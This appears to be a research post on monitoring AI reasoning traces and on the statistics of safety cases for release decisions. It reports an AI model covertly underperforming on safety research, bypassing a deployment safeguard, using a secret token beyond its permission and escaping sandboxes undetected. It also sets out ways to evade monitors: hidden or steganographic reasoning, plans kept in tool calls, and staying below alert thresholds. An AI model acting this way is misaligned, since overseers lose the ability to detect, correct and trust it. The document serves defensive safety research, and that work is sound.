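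The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. A model can do a lot of work in parallel, so it might complete 400 independent checks without writing anything, even if they would take a person as long as the 400-step calculation. Extra tokens can add room for parallel work even when they mean nothing. Schulz cites an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models did better when they could produce meaningless filler before answering.

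Even when a task requires a model to write down its steps, they may not appear in the reasoning trace. The model can keep intermediate results in its answer, a file, a code comment or the commands it sends to a tool. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks consisted only of tool calls, even at the highest reasoning settings. A monitor that reads only the trace could therefore miss a plan that the model had to write down. The monitor needs to read everything the model writes, and the text has to be understandable.

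METR's 2025 study of clues is the best direct support for the argument. When the models couldn't solve a clue without written reasoning, nearly every trace contained the steps from the clue to the answer.

### Schulz's two-part safety case

In October 2025, Schulz proposed a safety case built on this argument. It starts from a distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew between a trace that the model needs to reach its result and a trace that only rationalises a result the model could have reached anyway. The safety case has two parts:

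1. The developer shows that the model can't do the harmful task without written reasoning.
2. The developer shows that a monitor would notice written reasoning toward the task.

Schulz's example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. The developer would first test whether the model can do this when it can't reason in writing. If it can't, the developer would show that a monitor reliably flags reasoning about exfiltration. Even if this argument succeeds, it covers only one harm. The developer also needs to address every other route to a catastrophe, and any route that doesn't require readable reasoning needs a separate safety case that doesn't rely on traces.

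The safety case doesn't require a completely faithful trace. A model may pad its trace with irrelevant remarks, give a false reason for a harmless choice, or do some of its thinking internally, as long as it can't do the dangerous part of the reasoning without the monitor noticing. The invented dream in METR's example would not have mattered, because a monitor looking for the arithmetic would still have found it.

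Schulz's approach therefore avoids much of the dispute over hint tests. A low reveal rate for hints shows that models leave out influences they don't need to write about, but not that they could leave out reasoning they must write down to do a task.

### Testing what a model can do without writing

For the first part, evaluators give the model the usual tests of dangerous abilities but prevent it from reasoning in text. The results can overestimate or underestimate what the model can do without written reasoning.

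A model's score with its reasoning trace blocked will be too high if the model works through the problem in its answer to the user instead. The evaluator therefore has to prevent intermediate reasoning in the answer too. Otherwise, the evaluator will underestimate how much the model depends on its trace, and may dismiss clean traces that are good evidence.

A result that is too low is more dangerous, because it makes clean traces look like stronger evidence than they are. One possible cause is that the evaluator gave the model too little room for parallel work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a forum post, reports that Astra scored 77.1% on competition mathematics without written reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler raised its score by 12.4 percentage points. The filler contained no reasoning for a monitor to read.

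A model may also score too low because it doesn't do its best. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report on coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the hidden grading items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when it presented the work as safety research. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in real safety work, where most of the traces contained no obvious decision to underperform and the company's monitors didn't flag it. Marcus Williams, also quoted there, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. The motive makes little difference to someone measuring a dangerous ability, because a model that holds back for any reason will seem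 less capable than it is.

### How much models can now do without writing

In December 2026, UK AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report based on its tests of models before release. The report found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working even when the problems were estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way were estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

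The forum post estimated the same ability across a wider range of tasks, using Astra's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This was difficult because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. A curve fitted to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets on which Astra scored nearly perfectly gave 9 minutes. The researchers judged that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably around 15 to 40 minutes.

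One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail all the imaginary tasks, and that the data showed little more than a horizon above 8 minutes. This is a good objection, since a single untested assumption changed the estimate from hours to minutes. But even the low end is well above the 3 minutes or so that the same method gave for GPT-5.5. The earlier paper that introduced the method projected a horizon of 25 minutes by 2030, according to PulseAugur's summary, *Frontier AI models show rapid growth in internal reasoning capabilities*, and Astra may have reached that in 2026.

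A 50% horizon is also the wrong threshold for a safety case, which has to show that the model almost never succeeds. On the curve that gives a 19-minute horizon, Astra succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about a minute and a half, roughly a twelfth as long. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic time scale, so Astra would still succeed 20% of the time at tasks 12 times longer than the horizon, or nearly four hours. The four-hour figure is very uncertain because this part of the curve depends heavily on the imaginary tasks. Still, a developer can't assume that every task longer than 19 minutes, or 40, is too hard for Astra.

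The time a person needs for a particular task is a poor guide to whether a model can do it without writing. In the same tests, Astra's horizon was at least 15 minutes for competition mathematics but about half a minute or less for KenKen, a number puzzle solved by filling a grid by elimination. It was perfect at chains of up to ten lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can plan a break-in without writing therefore has to test it on planning break-ins, not infer the answer from its mathematics score.

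People also disagree about what a model could do with 15 to 60 minutes' worth of internal reasoning. One commenter on the post thought it was too little to plan an escape or get past good monitors if the companies were reasonably competent and the figures were accurate, but doubted both conditions. Another pointed out that even four minutes is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of a harmless-looking way to explore. These views are compatible, because a model may need a long trace to work out a complete escape plan but may not need one to decide to start looking for a plan.

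Some harms may never require much reasoning. Astra's weak performance on safety research could do real damage if it continued for months, and working less effectively doesn't require an elaborate plan. Neither does leaving a known fault unreported or approving another agent's bad change. For harms like these, the necessity argument gives clean traces no extra weight.

### What raises this ability

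In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* It covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. OpenAI measured what the models could do without written reasoning and how well they could change their traces on request, which is called controllability.

Models that predicted text better before reinforcement learning (those with lower perplexity) were also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

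The perplexity finding is the more troubling one for Schulz's safety case. Better prediction is the basic aim of a language model's initial training, so a developer that improves its model will probably also make it rely less on its trace. According to Инк, earlier OpenAI research found that developers can offset this by using a smaller model that writes more. Such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes short traces, and it is easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power to run.

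Changes in architecture could have a much larger effect, because they can remove the limit on sequential steps. Schulz describes two experimental designs. In one, by Geiping and colleagues, the middle layers run several times before the model produces a token. If 40 of the 100 layers in the earlier example ran ten times each, a single pass would be 460 layers deep, and the 400-step calculation would take two passes instead of eight. The other design, by Hao and colleagues, feeds the model's final internal state back into the first layer. The model can then reason for many steps without producing a token, so a monitor has nothing to read. Both were small demonstrations when Schulz wrote, and neither had matched the best models.

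The question became urgent just before Astra's release, when The Information reported that OpenAI had developed the model partly with a technique that makes it more capable but conceals its reasoning (Infobae, *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar*, 2026). According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but gave no details and didn't deny that the company had used greater depth. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was also an author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report this kind of change.

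OpenAI says Astra's architecture isn't the reason its traces reveal less, but outsiders can't check this. The company's own November study found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without writing. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that traces could quickly become much harder to monitor if models use internal looping or if agents exchange internal states instead of text. It asks companies to publish evidence of how monitorability varies with architecture and training method.

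An evaluator can learn something about a model's internal depth without this disclosure, because extra depth should improve its results in tests without written reasoning. But if the model can vary how many times it loops, the evaluator has to know this and test it with the maximum number of loops. Otherwise the model could do more internal reasoning in use than it could in the test.

### Whether a monitor would notice the reasoning

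The second part of Schulz's safety case can fail even when the first holds, because a model might write its reasoning in a form that the monitor doesn't understand. Schulz describes three ways this could happen. The model's language could drift until it reads like an unfamiliar dialect, and OpenAI's o3 already used some words in odd ways. The model could hide messages in ordinary text (steganography), for instance through its choice of synonyms. Or it could reason with concepts that the monitor can't follow, much as a layperson can't follow advanced mathematics.

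To test for this, evaluators can ask the model to hide its reasoning while giving it increasing help. Emmons and colleagues told models how the monitoring worked, suggested strategies, gave them private space to plan, used automated search to improve the strategies, and finally trained the models against the monitor. Specific strategies had some success, automated search did better, and enough training defeated the monitor completely. Schulz argues that a control case should assume the model has every kind of help that a prompt could provide, since a widely used model will eventually encounter descriptions of these methods. It is less clear how to treat training, because nobody has a good way to compare the pressure in such an experiment with that in a model's ordinary training.

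Another check is to have a second model paraphrase the trace as the first model writes it. If the first model still solves the task, the plain meaning of the text was probably enough for the reasoning to work. If its performance drops sharply, the exact wording may have mattered. The check is most informative if the first model never trained with the paraphraser, because during such training it could learn a code that survives paraphrasing.

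According to Financial Express, Astra altered traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens as instructed 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that models' control over their traces fell as they reasoned for longer, and UK AISI's more recent results agree. 凤凰网科技 reports that newer models were better at leaving out specified content but still had great difficulty doing so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. UK AISI had explicitly told the models what to omit in these tests, and it gave no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use.

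OpenAI reported no evidence of steganography in Astra's traces and concluded that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". A model that has to write a lot to complete a harmful task has many more chances to reveal what it is doing, so both parts of the safety case are strongest for long tasks. But OpenAI's conclusion could soon be outdated. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading trace monitoring in some tests, according to the company's system card, which thezvi quotes.

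Controllability may also be a less direct measure of danger than it seems. In some experiments in OpenAI's November study, models with more control over their traces were no better at getting past a monitor. Rewriting a trace when instructed to is a different task from hiding a plan while still using the trace to work it out.

When a harmful task needs no written reasoning, a monitor can check only the model's actions, and these are becoming less reliable evidence too. UK AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all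 runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which suggests that long and complex harms are easier to detect in actions as well as in text.

### The same clean trace for two tasks

Suppose an evaluator reviews 1,000 runs in which a model worked on a company's network, and considers two possible harms. The first is a short task, switching off a security alert with a change that looks like routine maintenance. In tests without written reasoning, the model succeeded in 80% of attempts. The second is a long task, copying itself out through several layers of security. Without written reasoning, the model failed all 300 attempts, so its true success rate is probably below 1%. With written reasoning, it succeeded in 60% of attempts.

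For each harm, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model attempted it in a given run. The monitor flags 95% of runs in which the text contains reasoning toward the harm, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and 1% of all other runs.

| | Short harm, nothing written | Long harm, reasoning written | Long harm, nothing written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per 1,000 runs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
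| Successful attempts | 80 | 60 | at most 1 |
| Successful attempts with a clean trace | 79 | 3 | at most 1 |
| All runs with a clean trace | 990 | 896 | 990 |
| Chance that a clean run contains a successful attempt | 8% | 0.3% | at most 0.1% |

The clean trace is no evidence about the short harm. The chance that the model switched off the alert is still 8% after reading the trace, so the evaluator has to check whether the alert is on. For the long harm, the same trace lowers the chance of success from 6% to about 0.3% if the model reasons in writing. If the model doesn't reason in writing, its chance of success was already tiny.

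However, the clean trace doesn't show that the model was unwilling to escape. A model that tried without writing anything would nearly always fail, but its trace would look just as clean, so there could still be a 10% chance that the model tried. The necessity argument therefore supports a control case much better than a trustworthiness case, which depends on what the model is inclined to do.

The 0.3% also depends on both parts of Schulz's safety case. If the model learned to disguise its reasoning so that the monitor caught only half of the written attempts, 30 of the 60 successes would have clean traces, and the chance that a clean run contained a successful escape would rise to about 3%. If a later model could escape in 40% of attempts without writing, the chance would rise to 4%, even with a perfect monitor for written reasoning. A developer would have to repeat both tests for each new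 model before giving its clean traces the same weight.

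## What detection rate a release decision needs

A developer that has measured its monitor's detection rate still has to decide whether the rate is high enough. Korbak and colleagues wrote that it is unclear how much monitorability would ensure safety in a given domain, and that a monitor's accuracy alone is not enough to determine this. The required detection rate also depends on how likely the problem seemed before anyone looked and how much risk the decision-maker will accept. With numbers for both, the developer can calculate the rate using Bayes' theorem.

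### The threshold for a single verdict

We can treat the whole examination of a model as one test for one problem, such as a willingness to sabotage its developer's work. The test ends in either a flag or a clean verdict. *r* is the chance that it flags a model that has the problem, and *f* is the chance that it flags a model that doesn't. *p* is the probability, before the examination, that the model has the problem, and *t* is the highest probability of the problem that the decision-maker will tolerate at release.

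A clean verdict multiplies the odds by (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*), so it is enough for release if

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*) ≤ *t* / (1 − *t*)

Solving for the miss rate gives the threshold:

1 − *r* ≤ *t*(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *t*))

With *p* = 10%, *t* = 1% and *f* near zero, the miss rate can be at most 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.99), or 9.1%. The examination therefore has to catch about 91% of the models that have the problem. If the decision-maker tolerates only 0.1%, the examination has to catch about 99.1%.

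| Probability before the examination | Detection needed for *t* = 1% | For *t* = 0.1% | For *t* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.1% | 99.91% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

When *p* and *t* are both small, the permitted miss rate is roughly *t* / *p*. If a clean result must make a problem ten times less likely, the examination can miss about one case in ten. If it must make a problem a hundred times less likely, the examination can miss about one in a hundred. False alarms matter much less. Raising *f* from zero to 20% raises the required detection rate in the first example only from 90.9% to 92.7%.

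### Choosing the two probabilities

The tolerated probability should come from an analysis of the harm the model could do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe how safety engineers identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and set an acceptable level of risk. They criticise AI safety cases in which a model counts as safe to release because its developer found nothing wrong with it at that point.

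Older industries derive a computer's reliability requirement from the risk of the larger system it belongs to. The best-known figure, for civil aircraft, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the requirement is less extravagant than it sounds.

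For an AI model, the corresponding step is to estimate how often a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe despite the other safeguards. Clymer and colleagues used a 0.1% limit on the chance of catastrophe as an example. Under that limit, if the other safeguards would fail to contain one misaligned model in ten, the decision-maker can tolerate a 1% chance that the model is misaligned and needs a detection rate of 91%. If they would contain none, the tolerable chance falls to 0.1% and the required detection rate rises to 99.1%. Better containment therefore lowers the required detection rate, but the developer can't count the same monitor as both the examination and the safeguard that would contain whatever the examination missed.

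Technical evidence alone cannot settle how much risk to accept. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, suggested that some systems could enter service with a less strict requirement. They argued that people should then openly treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, instead of overstating the technical evidence to justify it.

The probability before the examination, *p*, is harder to justify. It could be based on the developer's record. If a method has succeeded in all *n* attempts so far, and the observer started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). A developer with six trouble-free models would get 7/8, so *p* would be 12.5%. It would need 98 trouble-free models to bring *p* down to 1%.

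Even that is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new model resembles the old ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research did not show up in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi. A developer's record may also count a model as trouble-free only because monitoring missed the trouble.

For this kind of reason, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgment to remain important (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). But experts can disagree widely. With *t* = 0.1%, an expert who starts at 1% can accept a miss rate about 100 times higher than one who starts at 50%.

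Instead of choosing *p*, a reviewer can calculate the highest *p* at which a clean verdict would be enough. If an examination has a detection rate of 80% and the limit is 1%, that threshold is about 4.8%. The board can then discuss whether it is reasonable to believe that *p* is below the threshold, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

### What a long run without flags shows

Many release decisions depend on how often a model misbehaves, and the number of runs then matters. If the model misbehaves in a share *q* of runs and the monitor catches a share *r* of those cases, each run has a chance *qr* of producing a correct flag. With independent runs, the chance of seeing no flags in *N* runs is (1 − *qr*) multiplied by itself *N* times, which is close to e^(−*Nqr*) when *qr* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *Nqr* is about 3. An evaluator who sees no flags can therefore say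 with 95% confidence that

*q* ≤ 3 / (*Nr*)

If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. The detection rate and the number of runs affect the bound equally, so a monitor that catches a quarter of cases needs four times as many runs as a perfect one to reach the same bound.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result for software that controls aircraft and reactors. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. More generally, after *N* runs without a failure, the chance of completing another *M* without one is *N* / (*N* + *M*). For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

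Strong prior evidence can shorten the test, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that evidence. In one of their examples, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts only a thousand. To be convinced after the test that the system meets this requirement, the observer essentially has to believe it does before the test starts.

### OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks

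The simulation OpenAI ran before launching GPT-6 Astra shows what this arithmetic means in practice. The staff tasks came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI used those in which the agent had called at least one tool and OpenAI could recover the conversation and the state of the workspace. It then had Astra produce a new final turn for each task, leaving everything before that turn unchanged. Another AI model supplied the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor sorted any misbehavior into 11 categories and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

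Mild problems were common, with the monitor giving a severity of 1 or 2 to 13.6% of Astra's final turns and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the 34 more serious flags, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed this. In another, a safeguard permitted production deployments only from the main branch of the code, and Astra edited the deployment script to exempt itself.

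The monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, the level for broader misaligned plans. If it catches every such case, 54,218 tasks without a flag bound the rate at about 55 cases per million similar tasks. If it catches a quarter of them, the bound is about 221 per million. The monitor's true detection rate at this level is hard to establish because OpenAI had only synthetic cases to test it on.

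After the clean result, an observer with no prior opinion and a perfect monitor should put only about a 5% chance on another million tasks passing without a severity-4 case. The result still makes it unlikely that Astra acts on a visible misaligned plan as often as once in 1,000 coding tasks, even if the monitor catches only a quarter of cases. A claim that this never happens would need far more evidence.

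How much to trust such a forecast depends partly on how accurate earlier ones were. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method for 20 kinds of misbehavior, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and the team says it has since fixed the likely main cause. If the Astra simulation were too low by the same factor, the more favorable bound would rise from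 5.5 to about 120 in 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation worked about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, the changes a developer most needs to know about before a release.

### What the simulation leaves out

The bound applies only to work like that in the sample. OpenAI's staff use Codex for engineering at OpenAI, while customers use Astra for many other things, and some of them will try to misuse it. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use. The tasks also predate Astra, so they can't include requests that people make only once they have a more capable model or new tools to connect it to.

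Astra produced only one turn per task, so the simulation can't show harm that develops over several exchanges. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns, but those experiments were preliminary.

Simulated tools are another possible source of error. In a separate test on coding tasks, the team gave the tool simulator the original run, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. Astra's figure was 42.6%, so its simulation was somewhat easier to tell from real work.

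Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Astra's results show the same problem. In UK AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Astra took malicious actions in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. Nothing in some 54,000 ordinary coding tasks suggested a rate like that.

A representative sample can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling dangerous situations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If all the misbehavior arose in an identifiable 1% of tasks, 54,218 clean runs from that 1% would put an upper bound of about 5.5 in 10 million on the overall rate, assuming perfect detection.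 But it is hard to know in advance which tasks would produce the misbehavior.

### Why more runs can stop helping

More computing power can produce more simulated runs, but it can't show that the monitor reading the reasoning traces works. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011 about conventional software, where the monitor's counterpart is the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, so doubts shifted to whether the oracle and the test equipment could be trusted.

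In earlier work from OpenAI, the rates of misbehavior that an audit could rule out depended heavily on its assumed detection rate. Before checking GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, they could then rule out any new kind with a rate above roughly 2.9 in 100,000. If the audit recognised only a quarter of the cases and still needed ten to notice a pattern, that threshold would rise to about 11 in 100,000. Their evidence for the audit's sensitivity was that it would have found calculator hacking before release, but this is only one behavior, and a fairly common one.

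The more serious problem is that the monitor's misses may not be independent. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a misaligned model would misbehave in every run, and the monitor catches misbehavior in 25% of runs with no false alarms. If the misses are independent, the probability that a misaligned model produces 20 clean runs is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Seeing 20 clean runs would then lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 0.04%.

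Now suppose that half of misaligned models never reveal anything, while the monitor catches the other half in 50% of runs. The average detection rate is still 25%, and one clean run has exactly the same weight as before. But further runs soon add almost nothing:

| Clean runs | Probability of misalignment if misses are independent | If half of misaligned models never reveal anything |
|---|---|---|
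| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| 100 | practically zero | 5.3% |

The runs rule out misaligned models that sometimes show signs of misalignment, but not the silent ones, which never do. By the threshold formula, if *p* is 10%, a limit of 1% can be met only if at most 9.1% of misaligned models are silent, however many runs the developer does. For a limit of 0.1%, the maximum is 0.9%.

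To estimate this share, researchers would need to test a varied collection of deliberately misaligned models, rather than a single model, and count how many escaped detection in every run. They would have to catch all of 32 independently made models to be 95% confident that the silent share is below 9.1%, and all of about 330 to be equally confident that it is below 0.9%. Even then, the deliberately misaligned models might be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

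Astra's underperformance on safety research, which OpenAI's monitors didn't flag, may be a mild case of correlated misses. If the model usually leaves decisions to underperform out of its trace, an evaluator who has read a hundred clean traces would learn little from a thousand more.

Misses can also cluster in related tasks. If the 54,218 coding tasks came from 5,000 projects, and a monitor that missed a problem in one task missed it throughout the project, the sample would provide about as much evidence as 5,000 independent runs. The bound would rise from 5.5 in 100,000 to 60 in 100,000. An evaluator should therefore report misses by project, scenario and type of behavior, as well as the average.

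### Combining different checks

If repeating one check stops helping, a developer can add a different one. Suppose two checks each catch 80% of misaligned models. If their misses are independent, both checks miss only 4% of misaligned models (0.2 × 0.2), and together they catch 96%. If they miss the same models, they still catch only 80%. With a 10% starting probability of misalignment, clean verdicts from both would meet a 1% limit in the first case but not in the second.

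Real checks usually fall somewhere in between, even if different people build them. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same hope in software engineering, where separate teams write several versions of a program so that one can cover for another's faults. In experiments, this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason was that the teams made similar mistakes. Another was that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

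Two checks catch fewer misaligned models together when the same models are hard for both. Suppose each check catches every model in the easier half and 60% of those in the harder half, so each still catches 80% overall. If their misses are otherwise independent, both checks miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the harder half, or 8% of all misaligned models. Together they catch 92%, which barely meets the 91% requirement, instead of the 96% they would catch if all their misses were independent.

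The value of a second check depends on how well it does on the cases the first one misses. If the first check catches 80% of cases and the second catches half of the rest, the pair catches 90%. Two AI monitors that read the same trace are a poor combination, because a trace that leaves out the decision will mislead both. OpenAI's comparison of matched coding tasks is a better complement, because it exposed Astra's underperformance on safety research without relying on an admission in the trace.

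False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, the two together will wrongly flag up to 10%. The extra false alarms have little effect on the value of two clean verdicts, but they give the developer more to investigate.

Evidence about how a developer built a system also helps less than one might hope. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, a good development record gives the observer a better starting point for interpreting the tests. Together, the record and the tests justify more confidence than either would alone, but not dramatically more. For a model, a careful training process is a reason to start with a lower *p*, but it can't replace a check that would detect a failure in that process.

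### Required rates and measured ones

Published detection rates for Astra range from far too low to apparently sufficient. The following table uses results from OpenAI's tests, in all of which OpenAI told the model to misbehave. It also uses a starting probability of 10% that the model is misbehaving in this way and a false-alarm rate near zero.

| Behavior | Monitor | Detection rate | 10% becomes, after one clean verdict |
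|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack on a planted target | Reads everything | 100% | near zero |
| Deliberately poor coding | First layer of production monitoring | under 50% | over 5.3% |
| Deliberately poor coding, with instructions to avoid detection | First layer of production monitoring | 2.1% | 9.8% |
| Deliberately wrong answers on dangerous knowledge, with instructions to avoid detection | Reads only the trace | under 11% | over 9.0% |

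Only the first rate meets the 91% requirement. For the wrong answers, with a detection rate of 11%, 21 clean verdicts would lower the probability from 10% to below 1% if the verdicts were independent. They probably would not be, because a model that hides its sandbagging on one question will probably hide it on the next. For the deliberately poor coding, a monitor that read only the trace caught none of the cases once OpenAI had told Astra to avoid detection, so no number of clean verdicts from that monitor would help.

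A perfect score can also mislead, because it may come from few cases. To show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 91%, a monitor has to catch all of 32 independent cases. To show at least 99.1%, it has to catch all of about 330. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to secretly break out of a sandbox while doing ordinary coding, and the monitor that read everything caught every successful escape. The test used 40 coding tasks and 10 vulnerable sandboxes. The result would support a detection rate of at least 93% if each task had produced one independent escape, but only at least 74% if just the 10 sandboxes counted as independent.

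Developers can therefore close the gap for some claims. The best candidates are claims about harmful actions that are obvious in the record, and about long tasks that the model can't do without written reasoning. OpenAI tested the latter by asking Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems during software work. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the monitor that read everything always detected this. For such claims, a developer can collect a few hundred varied cases, measure the detection rate and compare it with the threshold. It has to repeat this for each model, because a successor may be better at evading the monitor.

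Developers can also support claims about how often misbehavior occurs, if the claimed limit is moderate. Showing that a visible kind of misbehavior occurs in fewer than one task in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs with a perfect monitor, or 60,000 with a monitor that catches half the cases. OpenAI already runs simulations of about that size.

Traces can't currently close the gap for sandbagging or other underperformance that a model can hide consistently. They also can't support the strictest limits on the risk of catastrophe. If a decision-maker started with a 10% estimate that the model was misaligned and would tolerate only a one-in-ten-million chance after a clean examination, the examination would have to miss fewer than one misaligned model in a million. Demonstrating such a rate would take more than three million independent cases.

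Other industries have taken two approaches to requirements they couldn't verify. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good development practice, which the two researchers considered insufficient. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry instead barred safety analysts from assuming that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its test results, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate protection.

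A developer could cap the credit it gives clean traces in the same way. If clean traces could lower the odds of misalignment by at most a factor of ten, a starting probability of 10% could fall only to about 1.1%. Reducing the risk further would require evidence or safeguards that still work when the trace reveals nothing, such as limits on what the model can access or a release to fewer users.

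## How developers and outside evaluators use trace evidence

Under rules that OpenAI introduced in 2026, a flagged trace can halt a training run within the hour, but a clean trace has no fixed weight in a release decision. The company does not appear to have published a minimum detection rate for either use. When GPT-6 Astra's traces became less revealing, OpenAI relied on other evidence and released the model. Less than a month later, it withheld the next model because it had seen misbehavior in testing.

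### How a flag can stop work

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident. Automated investigators examine a model's actions, the order of events and whatever reasoning is available, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert points to a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI extended it to everything Astra does with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

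This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which can make sense even if most flags are false. In the earlier example, only 8 of 108 flags were real. Pausing after every flag would still be worthwhile if an uninterrupted incident did more than about 14 times as much damage as a pause. A break-in at another company could easily do that much damage, but an agent exaggerating its progress probably would not.

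Half an hour is too short to resample a run or vary the scenario, so staff will often have little more than the transcript. They could then accept an innocent explanation in the trace and dismiss a real alert. An explanation that staff can't check against the actions should not count as proof of a false alarm.

The rule also depends on the priority the monitor assigns to a problem. OpenAI's production system pages the security team only for top-priority alerts. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage internal services and hide it, the model had some success keeping its actions below that level. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of 100 sabotage attempts but gives only 70 of them top priority. Someone who reads every alert the next day would see 95% of the attempts, but a team that relies on pages to stop sabotage in time would be alerted to only 70%.

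OpenAI has an AI reviewer read the reasoning and tool use from its most advanced training runs and its staff's coding work. The reviewer does this at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. NDTV Profit reports that the company is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. Without a limit on the time between checks, an agent on a long task could finish something harmful before the reviewer read its plan.

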